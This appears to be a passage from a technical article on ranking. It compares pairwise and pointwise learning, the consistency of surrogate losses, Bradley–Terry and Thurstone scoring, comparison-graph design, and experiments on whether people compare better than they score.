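Let a be the share of relevant documents that a pointwise classifier misses and b the share of irrelevant documents that it wrongly accepts. Their average, (a + b)/2, is the balanced error. If the documents are sorted by label, a relevant–irrelevant pair is in the wrong order with probability ab and tied with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). With ties counting half,

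1 − AUC = ab + ½(a + b − 2ab) = (a + b)/2.

The AUC loss is thus equal to the balanced error, or at most twice that if all ties count against the relevant documents. This guarantee is as good as the one for pairs. In the example, missing R gives a balanced error of 0.5 instead of 0.01, which reasonably reflects the effect on the ranking.

Extra information can't explain the advantage of pairs either, since Balcan and colleagues' method builds the pairs from labels on single documents. Pairing changes the weight of each document. R appears in 99 training pairs and each irrelevant document in one, so R counts as much as all the others together.

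Reweighting does not close the gap entirely, because the equation above concerns errors, not regrets. Suppose three equally common kinds of document have relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier that accepts the first two and rejects the third makes as few errors as possible, whether or not errors are weighted to balance the classes, so its regret is zero. But it leaves the first two tied, which puts its AUC 0.068 below the best possible. A scorer that reversed them but kept both above the threshold would fall 0.136 below. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) prove in *Beyond Surrogates* that, in general, zero regret in classification accuracy doesn't imply zero regret in AUC or nDCG, because accuracy ignores the order of documents on the same side of the threshold.

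The remedy is to learn graded scores. In *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, Kotlowski, Dembczynski and Huellermeier (2011) found that weighting the classification errors improves the guarantee, but that using losses that depend on the size of the score improves it more. For these losses, they could bound the ranking regret itself. Their bounds used balanced versions of the logistic and exponential losses, while Agarwal's later bounds cover the ordinary, unweighted versions.

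With unlimited data, the pairwise and pointwise logistic losses lead to the same scores, up to an added constant. For two documents with relevance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, there is a 0.36 probability that only the first is relevant and a 0.06 probability that only the second is. The pairwise logistic loss for these two is smallest when their scores differ by log(0.36/0.06) = 1.79. Logistic regression on single documents gives them scores of 2.20 and 0.41, which also differ by 1.79. The two methods give matching gaps for every pair. Gao and Zhou prove a similar equivalence for the exponential loss. It follows that AdaBoost, which learns from single examples, and RankBoost, which learns from pairs, are equivalent in the limit of infinite data.

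Pairs may still help when training data is finite, as it is in practice. Pu and colleagues trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, using the logistic loss either on single films or on pairs. Training on pairs raised the AUC from 0.9047 to 0.9212 and the nDCG over the first ten positions from 0.2140 to 0.2349. They see this as support for their theorem about classification accuracy, but that theorem doesn't apply to the logistic loss used to train the pointwise model. A more likely explanation is that a limited model trained on limited data ranks better when its loss is closer to the ranking error. The experiment used only one dataset, with a single result for each loss.

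### Sorting when the comparisons contradict each other

In the example above, the classifier's judgements form a cycle, with X over Y, Y over R and R over X. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest judgements is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier, minimum feedback arc set. Three documents have only 6 possible orders, so trying them all is easy, but 100 documents have about 10¹⁵⁸.

Finding the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise predictions wouldn't improve the worst case. Balcan and colleagues show that this order, like counting wins, can turn k wrong pairs into 2k. An approximate solution can do worse. Suppose a classifier gets every relevant–irrelevant pair right but contradicts itself among the irrelevant documents. Counting wins then makes no mistakes, because with m relevant documents in a pool of n, each relevant document has at least n − m wins and each irrelevant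 one at most n − m − 1. An algorithm that only comes close to the fewest disagreements has no such guarantee, because it gives disagreements among irrelevant documents the same weight as those that put an irrelevant document above a relevant one.

Counting wins takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 documents, while a scoring function needs 100 calls. *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification* (Ailon and Mohri, 2007) reduces the number of comparisons with quicksort, which picks a random document as the pivot, puts the documents that beat it before it and the rest after it, then repeats this within each group. On average, this takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, or about 650 for 100 documents with transitive preferences. If only the top k documents are needed, the average is proportional to n + k log k.

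Quicksort also halves the error bound. Its AUC loss, averaged over the random choice of pivots, is exactly the classifier's error on relevant–irrelevant pairs. In the cycle, for example, the classifier misorders one of the two pairs that include R, because it prefers Y to R.

| Pivot | Resulting order | Misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| R | Y, R, X | 1 of 2 |
| X | R, X, Y | 0 of 2 |
| Y | X, Y, R | 2 of 2 |

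Each pivot is equally likely, so on average one of the two pairs is wrong, the same as for the classifier. No method without randomness can match this. In a three-document cycle, every document wins once and loses once. If the document that a fixed rule puts last is the only relevant one, the rule gets both pairs wrong, while the classifier got only one wrong.

The improved guarantee is an average, so a single run can turn out worse, and Balcan and colleagues point out that nobody had bounded how much the result varies. To bound regret rather than plain error, Ailon and Mohri must also assume that the preference between two documents doesn't depend on what else is in the pool. Balcan and colleagues don't need this assumption because their classifier is given the whole pool when it compares two documents. The factor for quicksort's expected error goes back up to 2 when the ground truth is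 a full ranking instead of yes-or-no labels.

These guarantees all concern AUC, which is a more serious limitation for search. If the three-way tie puts R in third place, AUC falls by only 0.02, but nDCG falls from 1 to 0.5. Even if R is second, with one pair in 99 out of order, nDCG is 0.631. Pu and colleagues show that this gets worse with longer lists. For a fixed number of relevant documents, the factor by which regret can grow when AUC regret is converted into nDCG regret is proportional to n. When nDCG regret is converted into AUC regret, the factor grows only with the square of log n. Learning from pairs therefore avoids the amplification of regret for AUC, but not for nDCG.

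### Pairwise losses that converge to the wrong order

The bound of 2r assumes that the classifier has a low error on pairs. Training minimizes a surrogate loss rather than that error, and the surrogate is called consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error. The logistic loss on pairs is consistent for AUC when documents have yes-or-no labels, because it leads to the same scores as logistic regression.

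Gao and Zhou prove that the hinge loss is not consistent even in this setting. For any two documents with different relevance probabilities, the loss is smallest when their scores are exactly 1 apart. Three documents can't all be 1 apart, because the gap between the first and the third is the sum of the other two gaps, so no set of scores minimizes the loss for every pair. If the relevance probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.42 and the documents are equally common, the average hinge loss is smallest with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The last two documents are then tied, and the AUC stays 0.018 below its best value no matter how much data is available. Squaring the hinge loss makes it consistent.

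Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, study a more general problem, in which the data are preferences between documents and need not come from labels on single documents. Each preference has a weight, and the error of a ranking is the total weight of the preferences it violates. In one of their examples, the average preferences among three documents have these weights:

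- 0.25 for 1 over 2
- 0.5 for 1 over 3
- 0.01 for 2 over 3
- 0.24 for 3 over 1

The six possible orders have the following errors.

| Order | Violated preferences | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 over 1 | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 over 1, 2 over 3 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 over 2, 3 over 1 | 0.49 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 over 3, 2 over 3 | 0.51 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 over 2, 1 over 3 | 0.75 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 over 2, 1 over 3, 2 over 3 | 0.76 |

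The best order is 1, 2, 3. But the weighted logistic loss is smallest when documents 1, 2 and 3 score about 0, −3.26 and −0.79, which gives the order 1, 3, 2. The loss at these scores is 0.501, while any scores that put document 2 level with or above document 3 give a loss of at least 0.555.

This happens because the logistic loss pushes two documents far apart when every preference between them runs the same way, even if that preference is weak. Nobody prefers document 2 to document 1, so widening the gap between them always lowers that part of the loss. Documents 1 and 3 have preferences in both directions, and the loss for that pair alone is lowest at a gap of log(0.5/0.24) = 0.73. Document 2 therefore ends up much further below document 1 than document 3 does. The weight of 0.01 for 2 over 3 is too small to reverse this. With yes-or-no labels, a single number per document explains all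 the preferences, so this conflict can't arise.

Duchi and colleagues call preferences low-noise if, whenever document A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the sum of those two margins, where a margin is the weight for a preference minus the weight against it. The example meets this condition, since the two margins are 0.25 and 0.01 and document 1 beats document 3 by 0.26. They prove that even under this condition, every convex loss of this type, including hinge, logistic and exponential, fails for some set of preferences. Requiring larger gaps for stronger preferences doesn't prevent this failure.

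The theorem does not imply that the increase in error is large. In this example, the wrong order adds only 0.01 to the error, out of a total weight of 1. That order is even defensible, since document 3 beats document 1 in about a third of their comparisons and document 2 never beats document 1. The increase can be larger. With weights of 0.19, 0.5, 0.06 and 0.25 in the same positions, the preferences are still low-noise, and the logistic loss is smallest near scores of 0, −1.41 and −0.93. The order is again 1, 3, 2, but its error is now 0.06 higher than that of the best order, which is 0.25.

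Duchi and colleagues also propose a loss that is consistent under low noise. It is linear in the score differences, with a small penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. Minimizing this loss sorts the documents by weighted wins minus weighted defeats. In the first example, these differences are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which gives the correct order 1, 2, 3.

The test of the new loss used 100,000 film ratings from 943 users, with the difference between two ratings as the weight of a pair. The new loss had an average test error of 0.461 to 0.465, depending on the amount of training data, compared with 0.474 to 0.480 for the hinge and logistic losses. It had the lowest error in all but one of the runs. The improvement is small, and it doesn't show that the other two losses did worse because they are inconsistent.

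### Convex losses in general

When the average preferences contain cycles, finding the best order is the feedback arc set problem, even if the weights are known. Duchi and colleagues concluded that no surrogate that is easy to minimize can be consistent for all preferences unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, by Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, proves without assuming P ≠ NP that no convex function of the scores, pairwise or otherwise, is consistent for the number of violated preferences.

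Their proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, any point on a straight line between two near-optimal sets of scores is also near-optimal. Suppose 20% of users rank three documents 1, 2, 3, and the other 80% say only that they prefer 3 to 1. No user has contradictory preferences, but the averages form a cycle. Two orders are best, 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, each with an error of 0.4. A consistent loss would have near-optimal scores for both. On the line between those scores, documents 1 and 2 change places, so at some point they are tied, with document 3 either above or below them. If the loss were consistent, breaking the tie either way would give a best order. But if document 3 is above, one of the two results is 3, 2, 1, with an error of 0.6, and if it is below, one of them is 1, 2, 3, with an error of 0.8. So no convex loss can be consistent here.

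This counterexample depends on a cycle, so it doesn't apply to preferences that are transitive on average. But the same paper shows that convex losses also fail for two common search measures, average precision and expected reciprocal rank, using counterexamples with ordinary relevance labels. Expected reciprocal rank assumes that the reader stops at the first satisfying result. Suppose documents 1 and 2 are both relevant with probability 0.6, and otherwise only document 3 is relevant. The best lists are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, because a reader who isn't satisfied by the first document probably wants document 3. Learning from single documents doesn't avoid this problem. The problem doesn't arise with DCG, because sorting by expected gain is always best for that measure.

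### Combining the preferences first

Some of the lost guarantees can be recovered. In *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012) respond to the inconsistency result for a related task, ranking the possible labels of an item. They obtain consistency by replacing losses on pairs with losses on single labels. The pointwise loss is therefore safer for this task, contrary to the usual advice.

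Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, keep the pairs but combine the preferences before training. For each query, they average the preferences of many users and subtract opposing weights, leaving only the net preference in each pair. In the three-document example, this leaves 0.25 for 1 over 2, 0.26 for 1 over 3 and 0.01 for 2 over 3. Because the weight of 0.24 for 3 over 1 has been subtracted, the loss no longer penalizes scoring document 3 far below document 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 now satisfy all three preferences and bring the hinge loss to zero. After this step, both the hinge and the logistic loss are consistent without the low-noise condition, provided that the average preferences contain no cycles.

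Combining preferences requires several judgements for the same query, but Duchi and colleagues note that search engines receive many entirely new queries every day. They simulated between 200,000 and 1.6 million pairwise preferences from the relevance grades of 10,000 Bing queries. They trained one model directly on the pairs with the logistic loss. For the other, they combined groups of preferences into a score for each document and trained a regression on those scores. When the groups were small, the inconsistent logistic loss gave the better nDCG, so the theoretical guarantee helped in practice only when each group had enough preferences.

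## How are scores recovered from comparisons?

Repeated comparisons indicate how far apart documents' scores are, which a ranking alone does not. If 95 of 100 assessors prefer A to B and 55 prefer B to C, then A is probably much better than B, and B only slightly better than C. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models turn such percentages into scores, which measure the differences between documents but not whether any of them is relevant.

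Researchers in other fields have long used comparisons to measure quality. The meta-analysis *Comparative judgement as a research tool* mentions studies in which people compared pupils' writing, cold-brew coffees and images taken by spacecraft. Most studies get scores by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, though each item's number of wins could also serve as its score.

### Thurstone's hidden values

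In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions won't always choose the same one. He proposed that each sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and the judge picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

Suppose that the impressions of two samples follow normal distributions with averages S₁ and S₂, standard deviations v₁ and v₂, and correlation r. The difference between the impressions is then also normal, with an average of S₁ − S₂ and a standard deviation of √(v₁² + v₂² − 2rv₁v₂). Sample 1 wins whenever this difference is positive. If x₁₂ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls as often as sample 1 wins, then

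S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2rv₁v₂).

With a different correlation for every pair, this equation would always have more unknowns than the data could determine. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, the impressions are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The square root is then √2, so

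S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse scaling and saw reasons why the correlation between a judge's impressions of two samples might not be zero. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples, which makes the correlation positive. An unusually fine sample may make the other look worse, which makes the correlation negative.

If A beats B 75% of the time, x is 0.674 and the gap between them is 0.954. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.908. Dividing by 1.4142 gives 1.349, so A should beat C 91% of the time.

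### Bradley and Terry's odds

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it for chess in the 1920s. The model can be derived by assuming that odds multiply. If A has a 75% chance of beating B, the odds are 3 to 1. If B has the same odds against C, then A has odds of 9 to 1 against C, or a 90% chance of winning.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives several justifications for this rule. In one of them, a judge can compare A and C only through B. The judge declares A the winner if A beats B and B beats C, declares C the winner if both results are reversed, and otherwise makes no decision. A then wins with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and C with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the odds in favour of A are again 9 to 1.

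Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each item's score s is the logarithm of its odds against some fixed reference item, then the log-odds of item i against item j are sᵢ − sⱼ, and

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ).

With C as the reference, the scores of A, B and C are 2.2, 1.1 and 0.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Odds | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
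|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| B against C | 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| A against C | 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 91% |

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models usually give very similar results in practice. They differ more when one item is much stronger than the other. Suppose five items are ordered so that each has a 75% chance of beating the next. The last item's chance of beating the first is then 1.2% under Bradley–Terry and 0.35% under Thurstone.

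Adding 5 to every score gives 7.2, 6.1 and 5, but the predictions stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. To choose one set of scores, analysts usually make the scores sum to zero or set one item's score to zero, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

Multiplying the scores does change the predictions, and doubling them would raise A's chance against B from 75% to 90%. The unit of the scale therefore depends on how consistent the judges are. A more consistent panel that preferred A to B 90% of the time would put the documents 2.2 apart instead of 1.1. A gap in these scores measures how reliably judges can tell two documents apart, which isn't necessarily proportional to the difference in their grades.

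### What the models assume

Both models assume that a single score describes each item's quality, that the outcomes of different comparisons are independent, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. Under these assumptions, just 99 score differences determine the probabilities for all 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 documents.

Cyclic preferences violate the first assumption, but a single score per page can also fail to represent preferences that have no cycle. Suppose that half the people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and half want the car. Everyone agrees that one page about the animal is better than another, but people are split evenly between a page about the car and either animal page. The model can only fit those even splits by giving all three pages the same score, but then it can't also fit the preference for one animal page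 over the other. If each pair is equally common in the data, the fitted model gives the better animal page a 68% chance of beating the car page, although the true figure is 50%.

The independence assumption fails when an assessor ranks four documents and an analyst splits the ranking into six pairs. If A is above B and B is above C, A can't be below C. Fang and colleagues note that analysts can still fit the model to such pairs as an approximation. Asking one person to compare the same two documents ten times is riskier. If she remembers and repeats her first answer, the ten results contain no more information than one, but the model treats them as strong evidence of a wide gap between the documents' scores.

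The order of presentation can also affect the result. In taste tests, for example, people may favour the sample they try first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*, describe a version of the model that multiplies the first item's odds of winning by a constant. If the constant is 1.5, the first of two equally good items wins 60% of the time. The model assumes this advantage is the same for every item.

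### Fitting the scores

Real results rarely agree exactly with any set of scores. Suppose judges compare each pair of A, B and C 20 times. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times, and A beats C 16 times. The first two results imply A should have beaten C 18 times.

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. This is the same as minimizing RankNet's logistic loss over all the comparisons. The basic Bradley–Terry model has a separate score for each item, so a new document needs new comparisons before it can be scored. RankNet avoids this by computing scores from a document's features.

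At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 31 times in total, so its scores must satisfy

20 × σ(s_A − s_B) + 20 × σ(s_A − s_C) = 31.

This equation and those for B and C give scores of 1.72 for A, 0.86 for B and 0 for C. With these scores, the expected number of wins is 14.05 for A over B, 14.05 for B over C and 16.95 for A over C.

No formula gives the solution directly, but a computer can find it by repeated updates. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, works with strengths, π = e^s, and updates one item at a time:

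new πᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼπⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) ÷ Σ wⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and both sums run over all of i's opponents. If all strengths start at 1, the first update for A is (15/2 + 16/2) ÷ (5/2 + 4/2) = 3.44. The strengths approach the solution quickly. The table shows them relative to C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 4.69 | 2.64 | 1 |
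| After two rounds | 5.69 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Solution | 5.57 | 2.36 | 1 |

Zermelo had already proposed a similar procedure that reaches the same solution, but Newman's version was more than a hundred times faster in some cases.

Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins, which can hide serious disagreement between the model and the data. Suppose that A had beaten B in all 20 of their comparisons, B had beaten C in all 20, and A had beaten C in only 11 of 20. The totals would still be 31, 20 and 9, and the scores would be the same, but the model would be badly wrong about every pair. Analysts therefore need to check the predicted win rates against the observed ones.

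When judges compare all pairs equally often, sorting by Bradley–Terry score gives the same order as counting wins. The two orders can differ only when some items faced stronger opponents or took part in more comparisons. With such uneven data, the Bradley–Terry order can be wrong if the model's assumptions fail. The logistic loss in the example from Duchi and colleagues, which ranked document 3 above document 2, is a Bradley–Terry fit of this kind.

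### Unlinked and unbeaten items

If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, then adding 5 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the prediction for either pair, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. All the items can be placed on one scale only if the graph of compared pairs is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other.

Even then, the scores may not be finite. Suppose A beat B in all 20 of their comparisons and was compared with no other item. If the model gives A a 95% chance of winning each time, the probability of this result is 0.36. At 99% it is 0.82. Widening the gap between their scores always makes the result more likely, so the best-fitting score for A is infinite. An item that never wins gets a score of minus infinity.

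In 1957, Lester Ford proved that finite scores exist exactly when the items cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. This condition can fail even if every item has both won and lost. If A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but A and B won every comparison against C and D, the gap between the two groups' scores is infinite.

Some of the model's predictions may remain undetermined. If A and C always beat B but were never compared with each other, any probability between 0 and 1 for A against C fits the data equally well. Butler and Whelan give a procedure that finds such pairs, along with those whose predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Thurstone's model has the same problem.

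Search results can easily violate Ford's condition, because a passage with the exact answer may beat every irrelevant passage every time. If judges always pick the better document, every gap is infinite and the comparisons yield only the ranking, not the scores. Scores are recoverable only when judges sometimes disagree or make mistakes, because how often the worse document wins shows how close the two are.

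Newman's remedy is to assume beforehand that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. An item that won all 20 comparisons with an item fixed at the average score would then have odds of 21 to 1 and a score of 3.04. With five wins out of five, its score would be 1.79. A simpler remedy adds a small constant to the number of times each item beat each other item. Adding a half would turn 20 wins and no losses into odds of 41 to 1, for a score of 3.71. An unbeaten document's score therefore depends partly on which remedy the analyst chooses.

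### Which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair in a large pool takes a lot of work. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied how accurate the scores can be when the pairs are chosen in advance. They consider a class of models that includes Thurstone's Case V and Bradley–Terry, and measure the squared error of the scores, summed over all items. The table shows how the smallest achievable worst-case error scales with the number of items, d, and the number of comparisons, n, when the comparisons are spread evenly over the chosen pairs.

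| Design | Pairs compared | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | d²/n |
| Star | One central item with each of the others | d²/n |
| Expander | Each item with a few others, leaving no large group weakly linked to the rest | d²/n |
| Path | Each item with the next one in a line | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Barbell | All pairs within each half, and one pair between the halves | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |

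These are orders of growth, so designs with the same order can still differ by a constant factor. A total error of d²/n across all items is an average of d/n per item, so doubling both the number of items and the number of comparisons leaves the average error about the same. If each document needs to appear in only 20 comparisons, a pool of 100 documents needs 1,000 comparisons instead of the 4,950 it takes to cover every pair once. Shah and colleagues recommend an expander when the number of comparisons is small, and choosing partners at random usually produces one.

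A path is worse than a star because errors accumulate along it. With 100 documents, both designs contain 99 pairs, so the same total number of comparisons gives each pair the same number in either design. But the estimated gap between the two ends of the path is the sum of 99 smaller estimates, while any two documents in a star are at most two steps apart. If the documents are nearly equal in quality, the estimated gap between the ends of the path has about 50 times the variance of the estimated gap between two outer documents of the star. The total squared error is about 17 times as large for the path.

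In a barbell graph, the scores within each half may be accurate, but the gap between the halves depends on a single pair. If two assessors each compared every pair in their own half of a 100-document pool, and shared one pair across the halves, they would cover 2,451 pairs. If every pair were compared twice, only two of the 4,902 comparisons would link the halves.

Electrical circuits follow the same arithmetic. If each compared pair is a resistor, resistances add up along a chain, and additional routes between two items lower the resistance between them. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that when each chosen pair gets many comparisons, the relative error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for all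 pairs of items at once. Apart from a constant factor, the error in the gap between items i and j is at most

√(Rᵢⱼ × log d) + (log d)² / λ.

Rᵢⱼ is the resistance between the two items, and λ, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the whole graph is. The bound requires the true scores to stay within a fixed range and λ to grow faster than (log d)². A large barbell doesn't meet this condition, so the bound doesn't apply to it, even for two items in the same half.

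Shah and colleagues also tested five designs with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one design and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers of five workers at a time. The complete design generally had the smallest error and the path the largest, as the theory predicts.

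The theory assumes that the scores lie within a known range, which matters in practice because lopsided comparisons provide little information. Thurstone warned that observed win rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated gap between two documents' scores has a standard error of 0.2 after 100 comparisons with a 55% win rate, but 1.0 if the win rate is 99%. An outstanding document would therefore be a poor centre for a star-shaped comparison graph, since it would win nearly every time.

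### The missing zero point

More comparisons can't show whether the top-ranked document is useful, because the best of ten useless documents still ranks first. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) describes this as a problem with all comparative methods, since one item may be better than another whether both are attractive or both are unattractive.

Suppose that assessors label each document relevant or irrelevant, independently, and that a relevant document beats an irrelevant one. Pairs with equal labels don't count. Three documents with relevance probabilities of 90%, 75% and 50% then have Bradley–Terry scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Three documents with probabilities of about 9%, 3% and 1% have the same scores, because their odds of relevance also fall by a factor of three at each step. A search engine should probably show the first set and not the second, but the two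 sets produce statistically identical comparisons.

Judges can supply the missing zero point by comparing the new items with anchor items, whose quality is already known. In the example, each score equals the log-odds of relevance plus an unknown constant, so one anchor is enough. If the third document's probability is known to be 50%, its log-odds are 0 and the constant is 0, so the other two documents have probabilities of 90% and 75%. If it is known to be 1.1%, its log-odds are −4.5 and the constant is 4.5. Subtracting 4.5 from the other two scores gives their log-odds, which correspond to probabilities of about 9% and 3%.

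Converting scores to grades takes at least two anchors, because the unit is also unknown. Suppose an anchor with grade 3 has a fitted score of 2.0 and an anchor with grade 1 has a score of −1.0. A new document with a score of 0.5 is halfway between them and would get a grade of 2. This assumes that grades rise linearly with scores. With more anchors, an analyst can check that assumption or use isotonic regression instead.

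Anchors are most useful when close in quality to the new documents. An anchor that beats everything has an infinite score, so it can't serve as a fixed point on the scale. If the aim is only to decide which documents to show, a single borderline document may be enough as an anchor, because the system can show the documents that beat it more than half the time.

Examiners use a similar method to keep grades comparable from year to year. *Comparing the simplified pairs method*, from Cambridge Assessment, describes how judges compare scripts from two versions of a test. The Bradley–Terry model puts all the scripts on one scale, so examiners can see which marks on the two versions represent the same level of performance. They can then carry the earlier version's grade boundaries over to the new one.

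In search, assessors compare documents only for the same query, so each query normally needs its own anchors. These are expensive if people have to grade them. The yes-or-no questions that Schmidt and colleagues asked their language model served the same purpose without human grades.

Reward models have the same undetermined constant. Developers train these models on human preferences between two responses to the same prompt, then use their scores, called rewards, to train language models. As Fang and colleagues explain, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So if responses to two different prompts have rewards of 3 and 1, the first isn't necessarily better.

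## Do people compare better than they score, and why?

People usually make somewhat fewer errors when they compare two items than when they score each one separately. The advantage varies widely by task, and trained examiners appear to score essays about as reliably as they compare them. One reason for the advantage is that a comparison cancels any error that affects both items equally. But subtracting one person's two scores also cancels that error, so this can't be the whole explanation.

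### The data processing objection

A sceptic could argue that asking for comparisons never helps, since anyone can work them out from scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) link this objection to a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Q stand for the true qualities of two documents, S for an assessor's scores and C for a comparison worked out from those scores. Then

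I(Q; C) ≤ I(Q; S),

where I(Q; S) is the amount of information, in bits, that the scores carry about the qualities. Processing data can lose information but can't add any. A score on a scale with 100 steps can carry up to log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and a comparison at most one.

The theorem applies only if the comparison comes from those same scores. Someone who looks at two documents side by side may judge the difference without scoring each document first. Her answer then has errors of its own, and we can't tell from the inequality whether they are more or less frequent than the errors in her scores.

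Some judges do score first. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* had examiners think aloud while they compared exam scripts. Their methods varied, and some could decide only by marking both scripts, which was against their instructions. The objection holds for these examiners, whose comparisons add no information to their marks.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

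If people compare by scoring first, their direct comparisons should contain about as many errors as comparisons worked out from scores. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned each of 100 workers to either score or compare. The workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, distances between American cities, the number of spelling mistakes in paragraphs, the pitch of piano notes, the quality of advertising taglines, and the relevance of image results for the query "Internet".

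To turn scores into comparisons, the researchers paired each worker's answers to consecutive questions and counted a tie as half an error. For the five tasks with correct answers, the error is the share of comparisons that were wrong. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their error is how often the workers' answers disagreed with one another. On this measure, workers who all made the same mistake would have an error of 0%, and coin flips would give 50%.

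Shah and colleagues later revised several of the figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. In each cell below, the first number is for comparing and the second is for scoring.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, revised | Median time, 2014 | Median time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6%, 18% | 6%, 17% | 98 s, 181 s | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages | 13%, 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s, 70 s | 31 s, 70 s |
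| City distances | 17%, 46% | 17%, 20% | 84 s, 305 s | 84 s, 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40%, 46% | 40%, 42% | 144 s, 525 s | 316 s, 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20%, 31% | 20%, 29% | 66 s, 134 s | 66 s, 134 s |
| Taglines | 29%, 31% | 44%, 42% | 251 s, 342 s | 251 s, 342 s |
| Search relevance | 22%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 105 s, 185 s | 105 s, 185 s |

In the 2014 version, comparing had a lower error than scoring in all seven tasks, with the largest gap, 29 percentage points, for city distances. In the revised version, that gap fell to 3 points, and comparing had the lower error in every task except taglines, where scoring was slightly better. The advantage of comparing was large only for circles and piano notes, and was 4 points for search relevance.

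Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) report the sample sizes for these percentages in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. The age task, for example, had 225 direct comparisons and 275 converted ones. At that size, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so chance could easily produce a 4-point gap. The same is true of the 3-point gap for city distances.

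The study tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons converted from scores follow the same distribution. The test measures how often the first item in each pair won in each set of answers. It then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones. For six of the tasks combined (all but the circles), with 2,017 direct and 1,671 converted comparisons, the p-value was 0.003. This is good evidence that the workers did not simply compare by scoring first, although the shuffling seems to treat all answers as independent when each worker gave several.

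When the six tasks were tested separately, only the age task showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). The p-values were 0.083 for taglines, 0.187 for search results and above 0.5 for the other three. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that comparing and scoring differ more when a task is subjective, but one clear result in six is weak evidence for that. The test also doesn't measure accuracy. Piano notes had a 9-point gap in error and a p-value of 0.514, while ages had a 4-point gap and the lowest p-value.

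The comparing group has shorter times in the table mainly because it saw the items in pairs and so had half as many questions to answer. The numbers of answers imply that a worker on the search task made 10 comparisons or gave 20 scores, which works out to 10.5 seconds per comparison and 9.3 seconds per score. On the tagline task, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a score about 34.

### Errors that cancel

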